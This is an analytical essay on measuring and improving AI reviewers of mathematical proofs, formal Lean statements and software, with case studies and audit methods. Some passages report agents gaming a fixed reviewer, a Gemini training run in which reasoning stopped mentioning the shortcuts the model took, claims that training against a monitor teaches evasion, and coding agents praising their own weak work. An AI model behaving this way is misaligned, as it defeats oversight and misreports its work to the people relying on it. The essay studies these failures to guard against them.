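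The experts' grades also measure the performance of the whole system rather than the reliability of its approvals. The system fully solved 20 of the 24 contest problems, and Shao and colleagues report that the fully solved problems passed all 64 reviews. On the others, the model typically identified real flaws in its own proofs. This is encouraging, but four problems are too few to reveal much about the false acceptance rate. A system that approved 40% of its flawed final proofs would still have about a one-in-eight chance of approving none of the four.

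### Other trained reviewers

Several other groups have trained proof reviewers with simpler rewards. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward that depended only on whether its verdict matched the human label. The reviewer improved significantly, and its performance depended much less on the wording of the prompt. The researchers expect larger gains in judging the mathematics itself to require harder proofs and longer training, so some of the early improvement may come from learning how strict to be. *ProofVerifier* (2026) also uses a right-or-wrong reward, along with a second model that judges whether the review is fluent. A fluent review can still give false reasons for its verdict, which is the problem DeepSeek's meta-reviewer was meant to address.

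The balance of correct and wrong proofs in the training data matters too. Kong and colleagues selected difficult proofs for experts to label, and many of them were wrong. Training on these alone could have taught the reviewer to reject too much, so they added about 1,200 proofs meant to be correct, which models produced by repairing flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 then checked the repairs. These models approved more than a quarter of the wrong proofs in the group's own benchmark, so some of the repaired proofs may still be wrong, and training on those as correct would teach the reviewer to be lenient.

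Their finished system accepts a proof only if it passes all eight reviews. It scored 82.1 on a measure that combines performance on correct and wrong proofs, well ahead of GPT-5.5 on the same held-out set. It also improves on Intern-S2-Preview-35B, the model they started from, which approved 61% of wrong proofs in the benchmark. The comparison with GPT-5.5 doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the eight-review rule also makes the system stricter.

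Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used no human labels. They had Claude models write proofs in which every sentence came with a matching step in Lean, and Lean checked the steps in order. They counted the first step that failed and all later ones as wrong. A second model tried to separate mathematical errors from mistakes in the formal code. This produced 152,005 labelled steps from 10,634 proofs. The reviewer they trained reads only the ordinary sentences, so it can review proofs that nobody has formalised.

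The reward discourages a reviewer from giving every step the same verdict. On a flawed proof, 70% of the reward is the share of correct steps approved times the share of wrong steps rejected, and the other 30% is for the overall verdict. If the last two of six steps are wrong, a reviewer that approves everything scores 0, while one that rejects only the sixth step, and so judges the proof flawed, scores 0.7 × (1 × ½) + 0.3 = 0.65.

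The researchers trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B, in three ways. The first column of figures shows how often it judged every step of a proof correctly on their own benchmark. The second shows its balanced accuracy on whole solutions in Hard2Verify.

| Model | All steps judged correctly | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 48.2% | 37.1% |
| Trained to solve problems | 48.3% | 33.6% |
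| Trained on human step labels | 60.3% | 63.1% |
| Trained on Lean-derived step labels | 74.7% | 72.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, not trained for this task | 78.3% | 86.0% |

Training the model to solve problems did not make it a better reviewer. An earlier section described how training models to judge answers helped them solve problems, so training in judging may help solving more than the reverse. The higher score on Hard2Verify probably overstates how much the model's reviewing improved. Approving everything would score 50%, and the untrained model scored below that, perhaps because responses in the wrong format counted as errors. Some of the training may have only taught the model to answer in the right format.

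Some of the Lean labels may also be wrong. When Claude Opus 5 audited a sample without seeing the labels, it disputed 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled wrong. The researchers removed the categories responsible for most of these disputes. In each of the two largest categories they kept, Opus 5 still judged 13 of 30 steps labelled wrong to be sound, mostly because the formal code had failed although the mathematics was right. If Opus 5 was correct, training on these labels would tend to make a reviewer too strict, which is safer than too lenient when the aim is to trust its approvals.

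### Limiting false rejections first

A stricter reviewer is not always more useful. When only one candidate in a hundred is correct, rejecting that one may waste the whole search. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore set a limit on false rejections and try to reject as many wrong solutions as possible within it. Experts read whatever remains. With the earlier symbols, where p is the base rate, α is the false acceptance rate and β is the share of correct solutions approved, the number of solutions they must read for each correct one is

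1 + (1 − p)α / (pβ).

This is one divided by the precision of approval, so it translates a reviewer's error rates directly into work for experts.

The method splits reviewing into two jobs. A proposer looks for possible errors in the whole solution, then in its parts, then in smaller parts, always with the full solution in view. A validator receives one proposed error at a time and judges it 16 times, each time deciding whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The system rejects the solution if the share of "serious" verdicts for any one error reaches a threshold.

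Confirming a specific error should be easier than finding it. On research-level solutions, gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging proposed errors.

Nie and colleagues then trained only the validator. Every error proposed in a correct solution counted as a false alarm. For wrong solutions, an untrained validator with access to a correct answer judged each proposed error five times, and the researchers counted the error as real if at least three of the verdicts confirmed it. The table shows the share of wrong solutions the system rejected when it could reject at most 5% of correct ones. The last column assumes that it rejected exactly 5%.

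| Problems | Vote on whole solutions | Proposer and validator | With trained validator | Likelihood ratio of approval, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% | 9.1 |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% | 5.7 |
| First Proof (research level) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% | 2.5 |

If 10% of candidate solutions were correct, an expert without a reviewer would read ten for each correct one. An expert who read only those the trained system approved would read about two for Putnam problems and nearly five for research-level problems. That is still a useful reduction at research level, although the system's approval of a research-level solution is hardly stronger evidence than an approval from the reviewer in the first section's worked example.

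The 89.6% for Putnam problems is probably an overestimate. The correct solutions were official ones, while models had written the wrong ones, so the reviewer could have told them apart by style. The validator's training data also included other Putnam problems. It included no First Proof or Hard2Verify problems, and on those two sets training brought only a small gain or none. On all three sets, the researchers chose the rejection threshold using the test solutions. A threshold chosen in advance might reject more than 5% of correct solutions on new problems.

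Splitting the job seems to have helped more consistently than training did. With GPT-5 mini and no extra training, the same method rejected 60.0% of wrong research-level solutions, almost as many as the trained version of gpt-oss-120b. Nie and colleagues used the method with frontier models to review 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in all of them. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the preprints' main conclusions still held after corrections. In a separate paper on the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, the method found a mistake that human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed.

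The experiment also shows why DeepSeek's rule of 64 clean reviews wouldn't suit every reviewer. When Nie and colleagues rejected a solution if any one of 16 reviews by the untrained gpt-oss-120b objected to it, they lost more than 10% of the correct solutions on both the Putnam and First Proof sets. Losing some correct proofs mattered less in DeepSeek's search because it kept writing new ones.

### Training a solver against a fixed reviewer

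A reviewer's error rates can change completely once its approvals become a solver's reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment in which a correct answer had to get a whole list of replacements right, but the reviewer checked only the last one. The reviewer never rejected a correct answer. However, answers that got only the last replacement right earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor fully correct answers over them.

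Suppose that before training, 30% of a solver's attempts are correct and approved by the reviewer, 10% are wrong but approved, and 60% are wrong and rejected. Approvals then have a precision of 75% and a likelihood ratio of 7. If training makes every approved kind of attempt more common by the same factor, the rejected attempts eventually disappear, and the ratio of correct to wrong attempts among the rest stays at three to one. The reviewer then approves everything, and 75% of the solver's work is correct.

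The solver's share of correct attempts has risen from 30% to 75%, but the reviewer now approves the wrong attempts too, so a reader can't use its approval to tell which attempts are correct. On harder problems, most attempts may still be wrong after training, even though the reviewer approves all of them. If 1% of attempts are correct at the start and 4% are wrong but approved, the same process ends with 20% correct and 100% approved.

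Real training is more complicated than this. If wrong but approved answers are easier to produce than correct ones, they can spread faster and make the result worse. The solver may also learn methods that make correct answers more common. Rajput and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, shows that the gap between a solver's apparent and true error rates can be large in practice.

In experiments described in *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent trained on a reviewing model's approvals began adding irrelevant, complicated material that confused the reviewer into approving its work. The researchers stopped this by also checking the style of the output. Such a fix blocks a known exploit, but with further training the agent may find another. Baum (2026) likewise argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that more training against an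 imperfect safety monitor can make an agent better at evading it.

Retraining the reviewer as the solver changes, as DeepSeek did, guards against missed errors better than leaving it fixed, but only if the new labels expose errors that the old reviewer approved. Labels from experts or executed tests can expose errors that the reviewer never detects, while DeepSeek's automatic labels can expose an error only if at least some of the reviewer's reviews identify it. An independent audit of a random sample of approved work would show whether the solver's apparent progress is real.

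### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

A penalty can also teach a model to stop mentioning a problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without properly doing the task) to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of training any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

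During the run, language associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. Someone reading only the reasoning might therefore have concluded that the model had become more honest, even though the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If shortcuts also increased by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46.

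In a similar run where the grader no longer had access to the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop. However, this was one small run, and the measures of shortcuts are indirect.

The same thing could happen to a self-review if training penalised the solver for admitting a flaw. DeepSeek's formula mostly avoids this by lowering the reward for the flaw itself, whether or not the solver mentions it, and adding a reward for admitting it accurately. This doesn't work when the reviewer misses the flaw, because the solver then loses up to 0.24 in reward by reporting it.

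## Reviews in working systems

Outside experiments, people use a model's approvals to decide which work to read or rely on, and usually nobody checks how often those approvals were right. The best exception involved a list of unsolved mathematical problems, for which experts graded almost every solution that a reviewing model had approved.

### 700 open Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved conjectures, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, on the 700 problems that the site listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia writes its solutions in ordinary prose and includes a reviewer that also works in prose. The team couldn't have read 700 responses, so they used the reviewer to select which ones people would see.

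It passed 212 of them as potentially correct. Mathematicians, most of them not experts in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed these to 27, which specialists then examined carefully. In the end, the team graded 200 of the 212 responses as right or wrong and marked the other 12 as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended.

| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Open problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
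| Responses that its reviewer passed | 212 |
| Passed responses that people graded right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new, with no earlier solution found | 4 |

Of the 200 approved solutions, 137 had fundamental flaws and 63 (31.5%) were technically correct. Only 13 of the correct solutions (6.5% of all those approved) addressed the intended problem.

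Low precision doesn't by itself show that the reviewer was poor, because few solutions to such problems were likely to be correct. The study gives no grades for the 488 responses that the reviewer didn't pass, but we can calculate the most that its approval could have raised the odds that a solution was correct. In the best case, all 488 were wrong solutions, so the reviewer approved all 63 technically correct solutions and 137 of 625 wrong ones (22%). Approval would then have multiplied the odds by 4.6, the likelihood ratio. The ratio was lower if the reviewer rejected any correct solutions, or if Aletheia offered no solution to some problems.

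Even so, the reviewer probably saved a lot of work. In the best case, a person reading every response would have found one technically correct solution in 11, compared with about one in three among those the reviewer passed.

Fifty of the technically correct solutions answered the wrong question, often trivially. Usually Aletheia had chosen the wrong one of several accepted meanings of a technical term, because nobody had given it the conventions on Bloom's site. In other cases, the problem statement was wrong. Problem 75, for example, asks whether a certain kind of infinite graph exists. Aletheia solved the problem as stated on the site, which had copied it accurately from a paper by Erdős, but outside experts pointed out that Erdős had misstated it there. A stronger version of the problem was missing a limit on the size of the graph.

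Checking the steps more carefully wouldn't have caught these 50, although giving both the solver and the reviewer the site's definitions might have prevented many of the misreadings.

The experts didn't always agree either. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first solution to problem 1051, which justified an important step by appealing to "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". Four accepted this, but the fifth thought it wasn't rigorous enough, and discussion didn't resolve the disagreement. Feng and colleagues ended up using a solution from another run. Otherwise, the experts' judgements of correctness held up. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four as the team investigated further, but every reduction after the team shared its solutions with outside experts was due to earlier literature, not a mathematical error.

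### Conjectures drawn at random

Aletheia is now a year old, and current models solve much harder problems. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) measured how recent models perform on ordinary conjectures rather than on the successes that companies announce. They drew 200 conjectures at random, each from a different recent mathematics paper. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried them all, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tried those that remained, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those left after that.

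A solver could offer a proof or a counterexample, or report that the conjecture was unresolved. The first prompt included a warning that a claimed solution with a gap was far worse than an honest "unresolved". The three models proposed 125 resolutions, made up of 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples. For each one, a new instance of the same model received the source paper and the resolution and judged whether the resolution was correct. This fresh-context self-review approved 84% of them, including all 17 from GPT-6 Astra Pro.

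That figure is an approval rate, not a precision, and Jenne and colleagues warn against reading it as the share of problems solved, because no experts checked the results. The same approval rate is compatible with very different levels of precision. Suppose the reviewer approves 95% of correct resolutions and 40% of wrong ones, as in the first section's worked example. If 80% of the resolutions are correct, it will approve 84% overall, and about 90% of those it approves will be correct. But if it approves 80% of wrong resolutions, it will approve the same 84% when only 27% are correct, and only about 30% of those it approves will be correct. Having experts grade even 30 randomly chosen approvals would help to tell these cases apart.

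The study also shows that a model can refute a conjecture as written without refuting what its author meant. One proposed counterexample was the trivial group, which has a single element. Another was a graph with a single point, which the model called a "literal counterexample". Mathematicians often exclude such cases without saying so, or say so elsewhere in the paper.

The reviewer's instructions made it likely to approve these answers. For a counterexample, it had to check that the object met the conjecture's stated conditions and violated its conclusion, but not whether the conjecture's author had meant to include such an object. When the researchers asked the model this in a separate prompt, it judged that imprecise wording probably explained a substantial share of the counterexamples from the first two rounds. In one case, it concluded that the counterexample worked because the conjecture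 was missing a hypothesis. Review prompts should include this question, since the model could identify the problem when asked.

### A reviewer that sees only one step

Jenne and colleagues gave their reviewer a whole solution at once. *Solver Agent* (Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno, 2026) breaks up the review of long calculations in mathematics and theoretical physics. Its solver keeps a ledger. Each entry contains an assumption, derivation, computation or result, and lists the earlier entries it depends on.

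The step reviewer receives only one entry and the full text of the entries it lists. It restates the claim in its own words and checks whether the listed entries support it. It then tries to confirm the claim independently, by deriving it another way or testing special cases with its own software. Because the reviewer doesn't see the rest of the solver's argument, it has less to copy. It should also be easier for the reviewer to spot a step that relies on something unlisted, because it won't have the missing material.

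The weakness is that the solver chooses which steps to submit for review, based on which it rates as pivotal. It is unlikely to submit a doubtful assumption that it hasn't detected.

A second reviewer partly covers this gap. It reads the whole ledger, works backwards from the answer to the problem, and looks for missing steps and unrecorded assumptions. The researcher sees the answer only if this reviewer approves it, and any later change to the solution cancels the approval. But the ledger also contains the step reviewer's verdicts. Arslan's auditor often relayed other agents' conclusions instead of using the evidence, and the second reviewer might similarly repeat the step reviewer's approvals. An easy precaution would be to hide those verdicts until the second reviewer has reached its own.

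Morgensztern and colleagues used the system to prove a theorem in string theory and found it more reliable than ordinary chat interfaces. They didn't measure its error rates, and they stress that approval doesn't guarantee truth. The design's clearest benefit is that a person who doubts a conclusion can trace it to particular entries and rerun the calculations.

### Coding agents that praise their own work

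A reviewer of software can run the program as well as read it. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), by Prithvi Rajasekaran, describes agents that build whole applications over several hours. When these agents evaluated their own work, they tended to praise it confidently even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can show whether the work is good, but the agents also sometimes judged poorly on tasks with verifiable outcomes.

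Rajasekaran had a separate agent do the reviewing, but it was also lenient towards work by language models. In early runs, it identified real problems, reasoned that they weren't serious and approved the work anyway, even though its review contained the evidence for a rejection. It also tested superficially, so it missed subtler bugs.

Separating the reviewer from the solver made the reviewer easier to fix. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed its prompt to correct them. After several rounds, its grading was reasonable, whereas making the solver critical of its own work had proved much harder. The improvement therefore came from repeated comparison with a person's judgement as well as from the new context.

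The finished reviewer also tested each part of an application against specific criteria, which it and the solver had agreed on before the solver wrote that part. One part of a game-making program had 27 criteria. The reviewer clicked through the running application as a user would, and if the work scored below the threshold in any category, such as functionality or code quality, the reviewer sent it back with an explanation.

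In one comparison, a single agent and the full system each received the same one-sentence request for a game maker. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls. The full system produced a game that worked, with some flaws, at more than 20 times the cost. This comparison can't show how much the reviewer contributed, because the full system also included a planning agent that expanded the request into a detailed specification.

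The reviewer's individual reports are better evidence because anyone can confirm them by trying the program. In a later test, the system built a music program, and the reviewer found that the record button changed state without recording anything and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. The reviewer was less useful in judging the music because the model couldn't hear it.

Rajasekaran found that the reviewer's value also depended on the solver. After Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5, the solver could do more tasks reliably by itself, so reviewing those tasks became unnecessary. Review still helped with parts of the work near the limit of the model's ability. The formula for verifier gain also suggests that a reviewer's value depends on the solver.

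### What Lean settles

When Lean accepts a proof, a small program called the kernel has checked that every inference follows the rules. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this check establishes that the formal statement follows from the declared axioms and definitions. The statement may still fail to capture the intended problem.

*Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives a simple example, in which the statement "every prime greater than 2 is odd" is mistranslated as "if p is prime and p = 4, then p is odd." No number meets both conditions, since 4 isn't prime. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so Lean accepts a valid proof that p is odd, even though the theorem applies to no prime.

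Mistakes in research are harder to see. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes one from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The bound on density included an error term with a constant c. The project's statement allowed a different c for each packing, while the intended statement required a single c for all of them. The two versions differ only in whether "for every packing" comes before or after "there is a constant".

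Kallel and El Louadi list six kinds of mismatch for a reader to look for:

- The words "for every" and "there is" come in the wrong order.
- The formal statement is a convenient substitute, and nobody has formally proved that it is equivalent to the original.
- The project uses its own definition of a standard concept instead of the one in Lean's shared library.
- The formal statement covers fewer objects than the original.
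- A constructed object meets a condition formally, but its relation to the intended object is in doubt.
- A claim about computation relies on the project's own definition of a computer or of a class of problems.

Some systems now treat this comparison as a separate task. *KAPPA* (2026), which checks statistics papers, reviews each Lean statement before trying to prove it and doesn't allow the statement to change afterwards. It also puts Lean statements that don't express the paper's claims in their own category and doesn't count them against the paper.

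### How much is left to read

Kallel and El Louadi measured how much a person still has to read after Lean has checked a proof. They examined the files for the ten results in mathematics and computer science that OpenAI released in August 2026. The formal proofs take up 20.6 megabytes, and the files that state the theorems take up 55.6 kilobytes. A person who trusts Lean to check the proofs has to read about 0.26% of the material.

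Reviewing those few pages can still require an expert. The statement files contain 218 of the project's own definitions, which support 38 theorem statements. The reader has to confirm that each definition matches what mathematicians usually mean by the term. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using definitions from Lean's shared library wherever they exist, because many people have already examined them.

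The project's records label the files "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi take this to mean that no human expert checked the statements, though they acknowledge that someone may have done so without recording it.

Their example of the difficulty is OpenAI's counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, a problem about infinite groups. Within a day, a critic claimed that the groups in the construction failed one of the required conditions. A mathematician at OpenAI disputed this, others found an apparent error in the critique, and some people asked language models which side was right. The argument was still going on in late August.

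Kallel and El Louadi present the case as an example of their fifth kind of mismatch and say that reading the statement alone can't settle it. But by their own account, the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the usual way, so Lean checked that the groups satisfy it when it accepted the proof. A reader who agrees that the definition is right can reject the objection without following the construction, because a counterexample only needs to have the required properties, however it was constructed.

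Someone does need to read the rest of the statement, which has 223 lines and 22 definitions of its own. One of these defines a technical condition called property (T), but considers only representations at the same level of Lean's hierarchy of types as the group itself. A specialist would have to judge whether this restriction is harmless.

Kallel and El Louadi also argue that no machine can settle whether a formal statement matches an informal question. A mechanical comparison would need a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to decide whether that version was faithful. This is a good argument that the match can't be guaranteed in the way the proof can. It doesn't follow that a model must be worse than a person at judging the match, since a person's judgement has no formal guarantee either. Comparing the two requires measuring how often each is wrong.

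### Testing a formal statement

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, measured how often models accept wrong Lean statements and added two mechanical tests to catch what the models miss. Their method has three parts:

- **Model review.** One model compares the Lean statement directly with the original. Another translates the Lean code back into English without seeing its comments, and a judge compares this translation with the original.
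- **Numerical check.** For an equation, a program chooses points in the stated range and calculates both sides.
- **Vacuity check.** Once a proof exists, a program replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the same proof again. If Lean still accepts it, the proof didn't depend on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict one another.

The false theorem about p = 4 shows why the last check works. A proof that relies only on the contradiction between "p is prime" and "p = 4" would prove any other conclusion just as well.

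Mei and Douglas compared the combined method with single models on three sets of statements that already had labels. The table shows the false acceptance and false rejection rates, calculated from their counts.

| Statements | Wrong accepted, Opus 4.6 | Wrong accepted, GPT-5.5 | Wrong accepted, combined method | Correct rejected, GPT-5.5 | Correct rejected, combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
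| Special functions | 25% | 10% | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Graduate mathematics | 23% | 9% | 3% | 11% | 38% |
| Undergraduate mathematics | 22% | 13% | 7% | 8% | 15% |

The likelihood ratio of an approval is about 12 to 32 for the combined method, compared with 7 to 9 for GPT-5.5 and 3.5 to 4.6 for Opus 4.6. The set on special functions probably favours the combined method, because it comes from the researchers' own project and includes errors they planted. But the method also accepted the fewest wrong statements in the other two sets.

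The high rate of false rejections is partly due to the labels. In an audit of the graduate set, the combined method flagged 93 statements that the dataset labelled correct, and experts found defects in about two thirds of them. Many of these defects were in the original mathematics rather than the translation. Flagging those is useful for building a library of true theorems, but some of the flags would count as false alarms if the only goal is a faithful translation.

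One such case was a claimed bound for a broad class of functions. The Lean statement translated it faithfully, and every model that judged it approved it. The numerical check then showed that the bound fails for e^z. One case of the bound requires a constant C with |z| ≤ C|z|² for every small z. Dividing by |z|² gives C ≥ 1/|z|, which no fixed C can satisfy as z approaches zero.

The vacuity check caught a different error that every model had missed. A reference work lists the zeros of a certain function in order of absolute value, but the Lean version ordered them by their real parts. The function has zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so no zero comes first in that order. The assumptions were therefore contradictory, and Lean accepted a proof that showed nothing about the function.

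These checks can also miss errors. Many statements have nothing to calculate, and checking a sample of points won't reveal that the Lean version covers too narrow a range. The vacuity check can fully test a statement only after someone has proved it. The checks are useful because they fail in different ways from the models.

Reviewing statements in batches saves money, but it made approvals by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 less reliable. GPT-5.5 accepted 28 wrong statements about special functions when it judged statements one at a time, and 45 when it judged 16 at a time. For Opus 4.6, the number rose from 72 to 88.

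### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions, each involving up to three on-off switches, and the task is to find out whether some setting of the switches meets them all. With n switches, trying every setting takes up to 2^n attempts. The hypothesis, which dates from 1999, is that any algorithm's running time must grow exponentially with n in the worst case. Hundreds of computer science papers rely on it.

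In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic each proved that the hypothesis is false. Both companies published proofs that Lean had checked. The main theorem in both papers gives an algorithm whose running time is at most

2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The exponent grows more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis.

Anthropic disclosed what Lean had not checked. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the company's paper, which says AI models wrote the Lean proof and other instances of the same models reviewed it. According to the paper, "AI models, not a mechanical check, compared the Lean proof with the printed one". Anthropic's README for the proof also says that no machine checks whether the formal statement matches the paper. Anthropic kept the statement short so that a person could check it, but knew of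 nobody who had done so when it wrote the paper.

The models' comparison bears on whether the Lean proof matches the printed one and whether the formal statement is correct. If the proofs differ, the printed one could contain a mistake, but the theorem would still hold because Lean has checked a proof of it. A mistake in the formal statement would be more serious, because Lean would then have checked a proof of something else. Whether the Lean proof shows that the hypothesis is false therefore depends on the short formal statement and its definitions, which a person can read without following either proof.

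On 27 October, the day after the announcements, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider posted a note, *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that checked OpenAI's formal statement in Lean. Szeider found that the statement correctly expresses the intended result, though its bound is weaker, with (log log n)² where the paper has log log n. The exponent still grows more slowly than n, so the Lean version also refutes the hypothesis. According to Novaknown, Totó Busnello also read both companies' formal statements by hand but did not compare them with the papers.

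Szeider's note also shows why running the program can't replace this reading. On inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, the version of OpenAI's algorithm that achieves the paper's bound tries every possibility. No computer could store an input large enough to trigger the faster method, so no experiment could reveal a mistake in the claimed running time.

Another reader, Carlos Toledo, found a gap between the Lean proofs and the papers. Both formal proofs measure time on a theoretical model of a computer, while the papers give running times for a model closer to an ordinary computer. Novaknown reports that Toledo pointed out on 26 October that the step between the two models was informal. By 6 November, Toledo had reported further checks to close the gap for both proofs. Claude agents wrote the connecting argument, some of it in prose, and another agent reviewed the library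 code that supports it. According to Toledo's records, this agent's approval "is not human approval", and only a reader can decide whether the Lean definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook one.

A new proof lets people check the result without relying on either company's Lean files. John D. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have posted an 18-page refutation, which they describe as elementary and self-contained. They used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalise their ideas, but say the main ideas are their own.

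## Measuring a reviewer's error rates

An auditor can measure a reviewer's error rates by giving it solutions already known to be correct or wrong. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong solutions it accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct solutions it rejects. Medical researchers evaluate diagnostic tests in the same way, by running them on ill and healthy people whose condition they already know from other evidence.

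### Choosing the cases

The auditor should write down what counts as wrong before running the reviewer. Experts disagree about whether a harmless slip of notation makes a proof wrong, and an auditor who decides such cases after seeing the verdicts can easily favour the reviewer. The auditor should also decide what counts as catching an error. Rejecting a wrong solution is enough, whatever the reason given, if the system discards every rejected solution, but if someone is going to repair the solution, the review has to identify the actual mistake.

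Some of the wrong solutions should contain natural errors that experts have found in the solver's earlier work. These are the mistakes the reviewer will face in practice, but they take a long time to find, and the collection omits any the experts missed. Planted errors take less time to produce, and the auditor knows exactly where they are.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They made three altered copies of each paper and kept one clean copy. With a few exceptions, each altered copy has one error in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in a citation and one of a more general kind. The errors range from subtle to blatant; in the mathematics, for example, from a flipped sign in a minor term to impossible units. The three strongest reviewers found 57–73% of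 the subtle errors, whereas the two weakest found fewer than 5% even of the blatant ones.

Each planted error needs a clean twin, the same item without the error. Rejecting 57 of 60 solutions with planted errors would be far less impressive if the reviewer also rejected 50 of the 60 clean twins. Since the twins differ only in the planted error, their subject, length and style can't explain a difference in the verdicts. Arslan used matched twins in a supply-chain experiment and subtracted the rate of alarms on clean cases from the rate on defective ones. For a reviewer, this difference equals β − α, the share of correct solutions it approves minus the share of wrong ones it approves. In the 60-solution example it is only 12 percentage points, and it would be zero for a reviewer that always approved, always rejected or guessed.

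Someone should also check the test cases, because a planted error may be harmless and a supposedly clean twin may contain an error that nobody planted. In Arslan's study, one person examined a sample without knowing which cases had defects, classified every case correctly and found no unintended defects. Unplanted errors are harder to rule out in research papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best reviewer, GPT-5.5, found 71 of them but made 512 comments in total. Nobody checked the other comments, so some may be false alarms and others may point to real mistakes in the original papers. Clean twins are less likely to contain errors if they are solutions that experts or a proof checker have already accepted.

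Published false-alarm rates can be misleading because researchers divide by different totals. Zubeldia and colleagues report the share of a reviewer's objections to clean papers that are false. When they gave GPT-5.5 long instructions instead of a one-sentence prompt, its false objections to the clean machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9. But its total objections fell more sharply, from 131 to 69, so the published rate rose from 9% to 13%. A false rejection rate would instead be the share of the 15 clean papers that the reviewer rejected.

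### Running the reviewer as deployed

A reviewer's error rates depend on its prompt, tools and context as well as on the model. Zubeldia and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 in the same coding software, with the same tools, under two prompts. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, the model found 29% of the errors in the astrophysics papers. Given detailed instructions, it found 61%. The detailed instructions led it to write and run 21 Python scripts across those papers, whereas with the short prompt it only read each paper and replied. An auditor who tested the model with the detailed prompt would therefore report a miss rate of 39%, while a user with the short prompt would get one of 71%.

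An auditor testing self-review needs the solver's own solutions, placed where they would appear in use, because models judge their own work more leniently when it appears in their own turn. Planted errors only partly meet this condition, since the solver didn't make them. The auditor can put the altered solution in the solver's earlier turn, but should also include errors the solver made itself.

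Error rates can also go out of date. *Checking the Checkers* recommends testing a reviewer on outputs from the solver it will judge, and trying to fool it, because the reviewer's errors change as the solver improves. Litvak recorded the date of each test, since providers update some models without changing their names. A change to the solver, the reviewer or the prompt is a good reason to repeat the audit.

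### Labelling real verdicts

Test cases show how a reviewer handles known errors. To find out how it performs in use, experts should also grade a random sample of its past approvals and another of its past rejections, without seeing its verdicts.

Suppose a reviewer has approved 800 of 1,000 solutions, and experts grade 100 approvals and 100 rejections.

| Verdict | Solutions | Wrong in sample of 100 | Estimated wrong | Estimated correct |
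|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800 | 14 | 112 | 688 |
| Rejected | 200 | 82 | 164 | 36 |

The reviewer approved 112 of about 276 wrong solutions, a false acceptance rate of about 41%. It rejected 36 of about 724 correct solutions, a false rejection rate of 5%. An auditor who pooled the two samples without scaling them up would find that the reviewer approved 14 of 96 wrong solutions, a false acceptance rate of only 15%. The pooled sample contains a disproportionate share of rejections, so it makes the reviewer look much stricter than it is.

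The 14 errors in 100 approvals are also subject to chance. The 95% interval for the share of approvals that are wrong runs from about 9% to 22%. Even if the figure for rejections were exact, the false acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 52%.

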